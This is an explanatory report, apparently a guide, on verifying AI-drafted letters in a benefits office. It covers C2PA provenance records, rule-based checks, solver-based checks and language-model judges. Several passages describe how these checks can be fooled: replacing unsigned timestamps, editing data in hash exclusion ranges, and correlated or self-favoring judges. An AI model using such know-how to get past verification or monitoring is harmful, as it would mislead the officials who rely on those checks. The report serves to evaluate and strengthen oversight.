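| Level | What C2PA recommends | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small mark that a record exists, with its validation status | "Record complete and unaltered" |
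| 2 | A summary with the signer, time and main sources | "Drafted October 3 from the income manual in force since October 1. One automatic edit. Signed by the benefits office." |
| 3 | The full history, including edits and ingredients | All six records in order, with the passages and the text before and after the edit |
| 4 | Every technical detail, usually in a separate tool | Hashes, signatures, certificates and the exact input to the model |

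Level 2 is probably the most useful to the operator. It takes about five seconds to read, and it can reveal a problem with the answer itself, such as reliance on a superseded manual. The mark at level 1 can't do that, because it describes only the state of the records. A supervisor could use level 3 to trace an error, which might take a few minutes. Level 4 is for auditors and lawyers.

The guidance also separates statements that the signer's own system recorded from statements gathered elsewhere. A photograph's location, for example, might come from the camera or from a person who typed it in. Designers should label the two kinds of statement differently at levels 2 and 3. In the letter's chain, the search service recorded which passages it returned, but a clerk may have typed in the manual's date. One signature can cover both, even though the typed date is more likely to be wrong.

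### Invalid, absent and unknown

A single tick can't cover everything a verifier might find. The operator needs to tell at least four states apart:

| State | What the verifier found | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Intact records from signers on the office's list | Checks the content of the letter as usual |
| Invalid | A changed text, a failed signature or a missing link | Holds the letter and reports the fault |
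| Unknown signer | Intact records from a signer not on the list | Asks who the signer is |
| Absent | No record | Holds the letter, because every draft here should have one |

If the signer is unknown or there is no record, the check is unresolved, but this doesn't show that anything is wrong with the letter. For example, another agency may have signed a genuine circular with a key that the office hasn't yet added to its list.

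An invalid result should also come with the reason, because the cause is often innocent. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, an ongoing survey by a news-industry standards body, had covered 6,845 images from news sites by July 1, 2026. Only 15 of them (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest, and four of those were on IPTC's own site. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. Of the other two, one was invalid because the image had changed after signing, which typically happens when a website compresses an image again, and the other had an expired certificate. Six of the 15 manifests came from OpenAI, so a credential on a news site doesn't show that a camera took the picture.

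When so few images have credentials, a missing one is almost no evidence that a news image is fake. If 0.22% of genuine images had credentials and no fakes did, a missing credential would raise the odds that an image is fake by only about 0.2%. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that the absence of C2PA data can still count against content. In the benefits office, where the system signs every draft automatically, a missing signature is much stronger evidence that something has gone wrong.

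### Security flaws in C2PA

A "valid" result can still be unreliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's protocols and tested the programs that check credentials. C2PA claims that these programs can detect changes to the credentials and to the parts of a file that the hash covers, but the researchers conclude that it achieves neither. They trace the problems to the way C2PA combines its cryptographic parts, which are themselves well tested.

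An outside authority can sign a timestamp for a credential, but the credential's signed data doesn't refer to that timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace it, and the checking programs will display the new date. A false date on a benefits letter could make an old rate table look current.

Signing keys can also be stolen or misused. A photographer showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one C2PA-certified program still showed the image's signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes revocation checks optional, partly to protect privacy.

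Exclusion ranges, the parts of a file that the hash skips, allow a different kind of tampering. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored a photo's location in one of these ranges. The researchers changed the location, and a certified program displayed the false one without a warning.

Credentials can also fail without any tampering. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A benefits office that has to defend a decision years later would have the same problem.

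C2PA has fixed some of this. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They also criticize version 0.1 of C2PA's certification program for relying on what companies report about their own products. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, describe a stronger certification program that now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. Those levels would help a reader tell a well-protected signer from a weak one, but they don't address the complaint that checking programs disagree.

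Both groups warn against relying too much on credentials. Young and colleagues are particularly concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make real content look AI-generated or AI-generated content look real. They recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence to forensic investigators. The benefits operator is closer to an investigator than to a member of the public. If her screen hid a record from an unknown signer, she could not tell that case from one with no record.

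The office can avoid most of these flaws in its own chain because it controls both signing and checking. It can refuse revoked certificates, hash the whole letter and put the date inside the signed record. It can also have an outside authority timestamp its archived records again before the certificates expire.

### Do people read a signature as a sign of truth?

The largest experiment suggests that people draw conclusions about accuracy from provenance, but that the details persuade them more than a logo does. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw three articles from a more trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one. Some previews had no label under the image. Others had only the Content Credentials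 logo, or the logo with the source, date, place and a note on edits, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified the image.

The table gives the average rating without a label, on seven-point scales, and the gain from each version.

| Label | Transparency of the image | Credibility of the image | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
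| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The gain in transparency is what a label should produce, since that scale measured whether people found it clear who had made the image, when, and with what edits. The gain in credibility is more worrying, because that scale measured whether people thought the outlet's images were accurate, fair and unbiased, and a record of the date and place doesn't establish any of those. The full panel gave people some reason to expect accuracy because it described how the outlet had verified the image, but the version with only source details also raised credibility by half a point.

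The participants couldn't check whether the details were true, and some weren't real. Where Trattner and colleagues couldn't find information about an image, they supplied their own, and they used the same placeholder text for every image's edits. The ratings still went up, which resembles Li and Aral's finding that invented references raised trust in AI search answers as much as valid ones did.

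The logo, the closest thing in the study to a bare "signed" mark, had little effect. In the US it didn't raise trust in the outlet. Probably few people had seen the logo before, so its effect could change if it becomes familiar. The labels were more prominent than they would be on a working news site, which probably made all the effects larger.

In an earlier experiment, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested C2PA provenance labels on social media content with 595 participants. Trattner and colleagues report that the labels helped people detect manipulated content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. They suggest that people have trouble separating the credibility of a source from the credibility of its provenance record. The two studies' results may differ because Feng and colleagues included deceptive content, while Trattner and colleagues used only genuine stock and editorial images.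 The later study could therefore measure whether labels raised trust, but not whether people trusted genuine images more than deceptive ones.

Neither experiment tested a wrong answer with a valid signature, the case that matters most to the benefits office. The closest evidence is that source details raised credibility, which suggests that an operator who reads "Signed by the benefits office, from the income manual" will think the letter more accurate, whether or not it is. The wording of the mark should therefore minimize this effect. An operator who reads "Verified" may think that someone has checked the answer, whereas "Text unchanged since drafting" describes only what the signature covers, much as a browser's padlock indicates a secure connection and not an honest website.

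## Checks made by fixed rules

A deterministic check tests something by a stated rule and gives the same result on the same input. Verifying a signature is an example. A check counts as deterministic only if anyone with the inputs can recompute it and its pass condition can be stated in one sentence. The check behind the "Checks passed" mark on the cash-gift draft meets both conditions, because it passes if the cited document is one of the 400.

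The one-sentence condition lets the operator predict the result and dispute it. If a draft fails on the grounds that its rate table expired on September 30, she can open the table and verify the date.

### Repeatable checks without a stated rule

Some checks meet only the first condition. A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely next word, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) used temperature 0 to test models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and label it as a policy violation or not. In principle, such a model gives the same record the same label every time, and anyone with a copy of the model can recompute the label. But nobody can say in a sentence which records pass, because the full pass condition is the model itself, which in one case is about 4 billion numbers.

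A similarity score from a trained encoder has the same problem. PaperTrail uses a stated threshold, flagging evidence that scores below 0.55, but nobody can tell whether two sentences will score 0.54 or 0.56 without running the encoder.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that looks up references in three scholarly databases and scores each match by string similarity, which measures how closely two texts agree character by character. A developer could require that two titles differ in no more than 5 characters out of 100, and an operator could check that by hand.

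### What each kind of check establishes

Each kind of deterministic check establishes something narrow:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Format validation | The letter has a date, a case number and an amount in dollars | Whether any of them is right |
| Identifier lookup | The register has an entry under this number | Whether that document supports the draft |
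| Quotation match | These words appear in this file | What they mean in context |
| Date window | The document's recorded dates cover the date in question | Whether someone recorded the dates correctly |
| Recomputed arithmetic | These numbers, combined this way, give this total | Whether they are the right numbers and the right method |
| Software tests | The program gave the expected result on each tested input | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
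| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* illustrates format validation with an app that writes a motto and picks colors for a company. Ordinary code can check that the output is valid JSON (a standard layout for data), that the color codes are well formed, and that the colors have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1. A person or a model has to judge whether the motto suits the brand.

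People mostly use identifier lookups to catch invented references, which are becoming more common. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes a procedure for university teachers who mark computing dissertations. The teachers first check whether a reference's web address or DOI (a permanent code for a publication) works and whether an index lists the title. This step is meant to catch most fully invented references. They then compare the authors, year and journal with the index, which can expose a real title attached to the wrong authors.

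A failed lookup doesn't prove that a reference is fake, because an index can lack a genuine document. A circular that the benefits office issued this morning may not be in its register until tomorrow, so the result for a missing entry should be "unresolved" until someone has looked into it. The register is also an input to the check, so anyone who wants to recompute the result next year needs a copy of the register as it stood today.

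A date rule must specify which date it tests. Suppose the claimant writes on October 3 about a gift she received on September 28, and the old rate table was in force until September 30. A rule that tests the date of the letter rejects the old table, while a rule that tests the date of the gift accepts it. Both rules are deterministic, and only the office's policy determines which is right.

A program can easily recompute a sum, but this doesn't check whether the right amounts were added. For example, a program can confirm that $1,240 in wages and a $300 gift make $1,540. The sum would pass even if the manual told the office to subtract a deduction from the wages first.

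The strictest of these checks is the machine-checked proof. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small program called a kernel that tests every step against fixed rules of logic. *Position* (2026) argues that a language model can safely propose a proof if a kernel like Lean's decides whether to accept it, but that a trained model in the kernel's place will let some errors through. It cites a system that scored 95.08% on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with the Lean kernel certifying every accepted step. However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone has mistranslated "at least 10 days" as "more than 10 days", the kernel can still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

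### Matching a quotation step by step

Suppose the income manual contains the sentence "A relative’s gift is not counted as income, unless it is cash." In the manual's PDF, the sentence has a curly apostrophe, two spaces after "is" and a line break after "counted". The draft to the claimant quotes it as "A relative's gift is not counted as income." A program can compare the two like this:

1. It searches the manual for the quotation exactly as the draft has it. The match fails at the 11th character, because the draft has a straight apostrophe.
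2. It changes the curly apostrophes and quotation marks in both texts to straight ones. The match now reaches "gift is" and fails at the double space.
3. It replaces every run of spaces and line breaks with one space. The match now reaches "income", where the draft has a period and the manual has a comma.
4. It removes punctuation from the two ends of the quotation and leaves the middle alone.
5. It searches again, finds all 42 remaining characters in the manual and records their position.

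Without steps 2 to 4, which programmers call normalization, the check would reject many genuine quotations. But too much normalization lets false ones through. For example, a program that removed all punctuation would make "$15.00" and "$1,500" identical. Accepting near matches is also risky. "You have 10 days" and "You have 30 days" agree in 15 of 16 characters, so a rule that accepted 90% agreement would pass the wrong deadline.

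The quotation in the draft is genuine, so the check correctly passes it. But the quotation misleads the claimant because it leaves out "unless it is cash", and her brother gave her cash. A second fixed rule could flag any quotation that ends before the original sentence does. The comma after "income" would trigger that rule here, but the rule would also flag many harmless cuts.

Neither rule helps when the exception is somewhere else in the document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an airline policy whose opening sentence rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Exceptions appear only later, and one of them covers passengers who were denied boarding. A chatbot could quote the opening sentence in full, pass both rules and still give one of those passengers the wrong answer.

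### When the rules cover too little

Ancestor is an experimental program that scores citations by fixed rules. Each citation starts with 100 points and loses some for the age of the source, the type of website, suspicious wording, or appearing on a list of known problem sites. The program rejects citations that score below a threshold.

Its developer tested it in a small simulation that hasn't been through peer review. The program received about 48 genuine citations and 52 that were fabricated or came from conspiracy material. It rejected 19, and all 19 were fabricated:

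$$\text{precision} = \frac{19}{19} = 1.00 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{19}{52} = 0.37$$

An operator could trust this check when it rejected a citation but learned very little when it accepted one, because 33 of the 81 accepted citations (41%) were fabricated, compared with 52% before the check.

The rules mainly caught obvious cases, and fabricated health claims without telltale words often passed. No rule checked whether the source existed, so looking up identifiers would probably have caught many more. The developer could find this gap because the program records every penalty behind each score. The recall figure may not hold for fabrications that a language model produces, because the developer wrote the fabricated citations by hand and their ages differed from those of the genuine ones.

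### When the rule itself is wrong

A rule can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from an issue report in one of 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes only if the fixed program passes every test. The model doesn't see the tests.

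In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes its audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the cases, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One required a function with the name "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
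- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the report hadn't asked for. In one case the report described a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- The other 7 had assorted problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The 82 problems are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest. Even 16% is a lot for a set that OpenAI created in 2024 by having three experts review every problem to remove such flaws.

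Bad tests also make a pass less reliable as evidence of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't ask for, and the model referred in its reasoning to the software version that had introduced it. That pass was evidence of what the model had read in training as well as its skill.

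OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. But the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

Much simpler rules can go wrong in the same way. Chrome for Developers gives the motto's limit as "under 6 words" in one place and as six words or fewer in the sample code, so a six-word motto fails the first version and passes the second. At the benefits office, a rule that required the phrase "within 10 days" would reject a letter with the correct statement "You have 10 days to report it."

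### Hybrid checks

Much of what an operator wants to check is in ordinary prose, which a fixed rule can't interpret. A hybrid check has a model interpret the text first, then applies a fixed rule to the result. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a hybrid check for references that searches scholarly databases and has a language model score how well each reference matches the records it finds. Fixed cut-offs then sort the references into exact matches, minor errors and fabrications, so the outcome still depends on the model's judgment.

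Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a more elaborate version called Automated Reasoning checks. Language models first translate an organization's policy document into rules of formal logic, which staff can review and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, several models translate the question and answer into the same logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then compares the answer with the rules.

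AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a policy under which full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says yes. The models translate her situation into two facts, "full-time = true" and "months of service = 18", and the answer into the claim "eligible = true". The solver finds that the claim follows from the rule and the facts, and returns "Valid".

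With *M* for the policy's rules, *P* for the facts and *C* for the claim, the possible results are:

| Result | What the solver found | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* prove *C* | Pass |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* prove that *C* is false | Failure |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* prove neither | The answer depends on a missing fact |
| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M*, or the rules conflict | Someone has to correct the facts or the rules |
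| Ambiguous, untranslated or too complex | No usable translation, or one too complex to process | Unresolved |

The method can catch mistakes that are hard to notice. An, Bayless and colleagues use the example of a park where regular admission is $50 and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in during the low season, and a chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports it:

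$$(50 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 + 10) \times 1.10 = 35.75$$

A check that only recomputed this sum would pass it. But visitors can also buy credit at $0.60 for each dollar of admission. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the fee to $38.125, but the senior can pay $15 of that with credit that costs her $9. Her total is then

$$(38.125 - 15 + 9) \times 1.10 = 35.34$$

and she can get in. The solver found this case and returned "Satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

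### The error a solver can't detect

The solver works only on the translation. Suppose another full-time employee writes that she has worked there for 18 weeks, and the models translate this as "months of service = 18". The solver applies its logic correctly to the wrong number and again returns "Valid", although she has worked there for only about four months. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and that the result is reliable only if the translation is right. Under the definition, anyone can rerun the solver on the same formulas, but there is no one-sentence rule for turning the prose into formulas.

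AWS's main safeguard is to have several models translate the same text independently. The confidence score is the share of models that agree, and An, Bayless and colleagues say that all three must agree by default. This filters out a mistake by one model, but if all three misread "18 weeks" as 18 months, the wrong translation still gets a confidence score of 1.0.

Some of the text may also never reach the solver. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might come back as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service reports the parts it couldn't translate, but a screen that shows only "Valid" would hide that report. The service also doesn't block anything, so the customer's software has to do that.

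*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies translations that are wrong but lead to the expected verdict. For example, a model may write "less than" where the problem has "greater than", and the solver may still report that the conditions can all be met. The paper calls a translation equivalent to a reference translation if each implies the other, which a solver can test by looking for a case where one holds and the other doesn't. The researchers paired correct translations with incorrect ones that had the same verdict. Because of this pairing, any score based on the verdict alone is tied within every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. This result doesn't apply to checks that also use the original text.

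Checking a translation against the original problem helps a lot. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to read both and estimate the probability that the translation is right. On 950 translations, 260 of which were wrong despite giving the expected verdict, the model reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five translations. Its score doesn't vary between runs, but the condition for passing can't be stated in one sentence, so it adds a model-judged check to the hybrid check.

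### What the 99% figure measures

AWS announced Automated Reasoning checks in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it claimed more specifically "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It repeated the 99% figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

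A reader would probably take this to mean that the service recognizes 99 of every 100 correct answers. In An, Bayless and colleagues' main test it recognized about 15. Most of these researchers work at AWS, and the closest figure in their paper is what they call soundness, the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The test had 563 question-and-answer pairs, and they ran each one three times:

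| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10 wrong approvals / 1,689 decisions | 99.4% |
| Precision | 169 right approvals / 179 approvals | 94.4% |
| Recall | 169 right approvals / 1,131 correct answers | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | 717 right decisions / 1,689 decisions | about 42% |

A check that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness. An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall as well as soundness. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots at scale and want to know how often a request will get a wrong approval. The benefits operator is looking at a draft already marked "Valid", so she needs to know how often that mark is wrong. In this test, about 1 in 18 "Valid" marks was wrong.

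A third of the answers in the test were wrong by design. If only 100 of the office's 1,000 drafts were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the check would approve 134 right drafts and 2 wrong ones. Only about 1.3% of approved drafts would be wrong, so "Valid" would be a strong signal. Its absence would be a weak one, because 766 right drafts would also go unapproved, and about 11% of unapproved drafts would be wrong, compared with 10% of all drafts.

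At the same base rate, the panel of model judges with the highest soundness in the test would approve 291 right drafts and 5 wrong ones. About 1.8% of its approvals would be wrong, so the solver does only modestly better on this measure, and it approves fewer than half as many drafts.

Several features of the test make its results hard to apply in an office. The researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and they note that real chatbot errors may look different. Nobody had corrected the translated policies, which probably lowered the scores. In a small case study of the airline's policy, human corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18. But the correctors had run some of the tests while they worked, and only about a third of the tests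 were held out.

Correcting that one policy took several hours. An, Bayless and colleagues say that numerical tables and cross-references are hard to translate without human review, and the benefits office's 400 documents are full of rate tables and notices that amend other notices. All of these accuracy figures come from Amazon's own tests on data it hasn't released, and no outside group appears to have published a test of the service.

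## Checks made by a language model

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the income manual, but deciding whether the quotation supports the letter requires reading it. For this, developers often use a judged check, in which a language model or another trained model returns a verdict.

### From a claim to a tick

Suppose a full-time student writes to the benefits office to ask whether she can get benefits, and the assistant drafts "Yes, you can get benefits while you study full-time." The draft cites an office rule: "A student enrolled at least half-time is eligible only if she works 20 or more hours a week." Her letter doesn't mention a job. The rule supports the draft if she works enough hours and contradicts it otherwise.

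A judged check might process the draft like this:

1. Software turns the sentence into a claim that makes sense on its own: "This claimant, a full-time student, can get benefits."
2. It puts the claim next to the cited rule and, ideally, the claimant's letter. Without the letter, the judge can't tell whether she meets the condition.
3. It adds instructions, including a rubric that defines each score.
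4. The model writes a short reason and a score from 1 to 5.
5. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 4, a score of 4 or 5 puts a tick on the screen.

The result for this claim depends heavily on the rubric. If the rubric covers only how well the rule supports the claim, the model may well give a 4, because the rule is about student eligibility and some students do qualify. A stricter rubric could reserve 4 and 5 for claims whose conditions the letter satisfies, and assign 3 to claims with an open condition. The model should then give a 3, and the claim would fail and lose its tick unless the threshold were lowered to 3.

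A threshold that suits one judge may not suit another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), several models scored the same answers from 1 to 10, and the scores differed by about two points between models. The code also has to find the score in the model's reply. In a trial where Gemini 2.5 Pro could reply in free text, the code failed to extract a verdict about 24% of the time, so Ayyagari later made the judges fill in a fixed field. A reply that the code can't read should count as unresolved, not as a pass.

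### Smaller models that score support

A judge can be a small classifier that returns probabilities instead of writing text. Developers can train one on many labeled pairs of texts to do natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Given the rule and the claim, the classifier returns a probability for each of these three outcomes.

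In the student's case, the probabilities might be 0.55 for entailment, 0.40 for neither and 0.05 for contradiction. The claim would pass with a cut-off of 0.5 but fail with one of 0.7. Such a classifier takes little compute to run, but it doesn't give a reason, so the operator can't see that the problem is the missing working hours.

Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The vendor of one decision model, Jev, warns that it may read scope and negation too literally, which could matter for a phrase like "only if". But language models explicitly told to heed scope and negation repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models and couldn't determine why the errors overlapped.

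### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge model's verdict on the same input can change between runs, even at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, at that temperature and with a fixed model version. On two of the benchmarks, the judges had to pick the better of two answers.

The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5%. Among comparisons where its verdict ever flipped, the rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight had any flips. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5% and 10%.

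The cause may be that cloud servers process many customers' requests together. The grouping can change how the computer rounds numbers, which is enough to change a close decision. Ayyagari didn't test this explanation. All four judges ran on one Google platform, so other services may behave differently.

Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of about 14% for two judges across 29 tasks at temperature 1.0. GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate was 56% on one reasoning task.

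These flips matter more to an operator than to someone ranking models. Gemini's flips largely averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs. But the operator approves one letter at a time. If the student's claim scores 3 on one run and 4 on the next, whether the operator sees a tick or a flag depends on chance. The office could run the check three times and mark the claim unresolved when the verdicts differ.

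### Order, wording and length

A model judge can also be consistent and wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored the order would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from that, although its reliability across repeated runs was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was within 0.5 percentage points of 50%.

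Swapping the order of the two answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, and on 17% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. A support check usually has no pair of answers to swap, but if it has several passages, an office can shuffle them to see whether the verdict changes.

There is less evidence on wording. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt, so they couldn't measure how much the instructions matter. Ayyagari cites a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which superficial changes to a text flipped safety judges' verdicts. An office could test for this by adding a harmless phrase such as "According to our records" to some claims and rerunning the check.

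Language-model judges seem less biased toward longer answers than they used to be. Earlier studies found this bias, but in Norman and colleagues' tests the correlation between answer length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. That result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring length, so it may not hold for other rubrics.

### Favoring a model's own kind

Ayyagari also cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models recognize and prefer their own writing. A model that both drafts and judges the letters may therefore be too lenient.

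A judge can also be too lenient because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, so the judge marked a wrong answer correct when it had given the same one. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own provider or family. Writing style can't explain this, because the method compared only the answers.

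In the benefits office, the assistant and the judge might both have learned that reporting deadlines are usually 30 days. Telling the judge to use only the cited passage gives some protection, but the judge can still read a familiar figure into a vague passage. Using a judge from another company might reduce any preference for the assistant's style, but it may still make some of the same mistakes as the assistant.

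### What shared errors do to a second opinion

Suppose the office uses two judges and passes a draft only when both approve it. Each judge misses 20% of wrong drafts. If their errors are independent, 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of wrong drafts pass. If they miss the same drafts, 20% pass, because the second judge catches none of the drafts the first one missed.

Most pairs of judges will be somewhere in between. If each judge misses a share *m* of wrong drafts and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

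$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, of 100 wrong drafts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.21 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 13 |
| 1 | 20 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The average error correlation was 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with two prompts each. It was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. Those three were 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The judges were choosing between two answers, so the middle rows only illustrate what might happen in a support check.

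A common way to summarize the overlap is the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones. This study is closer to a support check, because the judges decided whether one text entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people per item.

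All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. They all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In another set of the same kind, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. People disagreed about many of these items, so judges would probably do better on clear-cut benefits claims, but the overlap in errors is still a reason to be cautious about a unanimous panel.

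Choosing judges with more independent errors doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six stronger ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, while the three strongest judges reached 93.3% despite their shared errors. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three strongest judges.

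Giving two judges different prompts is unlikely to make their errors much less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in error correlation between judges with the same prompt style and judges with different ones. An office can learn more by counting how many of its own wrong drafts both judges miss. It's also useful to count false alarms, because requiring both judges to approve a draft can nearly double them. If each judge independently flags 10% of correct drafts, 19% will be flagged by at least one judge.

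### Measuring a judge against human labels

To measure a judge's accuracy, experts label a sample of drafts as right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the office then compares the two. The office should calculate the judge's error rate separately for wrong drafts and right ones, because a judge's verdicts can match the experts' labels on most drafts even if it misses every wrong one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a judge that flags 80% of the wrong drafts and passes 90% of the right ones matches the experts on 890 drafts, fewer than the 900 matched by a judge that passes every draft.

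Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

The first judge flags 17% of all drafts and the experts reject 10%, so *C* is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764. The first judge's kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.764) / 0.236 = 0.53. For the judge that passes everything, *A* and *C* are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

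Norman and colleagues show how much correcting for chance agreement can change a judge's apparent quality. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 66.7% of JudgeBench items, but its kappa was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, the best judge's agreement was 84.9% and its kappa was 0.51, but part of that gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people rated as equal. With three equally likely labels, correcting for chance alone would reduce 84.9% only to about 0.77.

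A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The benefits office therefore needs labels on its own claims.

The sample also needs enough wrong drafts. In a random sample of 200 drafts, about 20 will be wrong if the error rate is 10%. If the judge flags 16 of those 20, its true sensitivity could be from about 58% to 92%. Some of the claims should go to two experts, because if the experts often disagree, their labels are a poor standard for the judge.

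Measuring the flip rate requires no labels. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, and Ayyagari recommends at least five. The office has to turn off caching, which stores replies and returns them when the same request is repeated. Otherwise, each repeat would return the stored verdict.

### From a flag rate to an error rate

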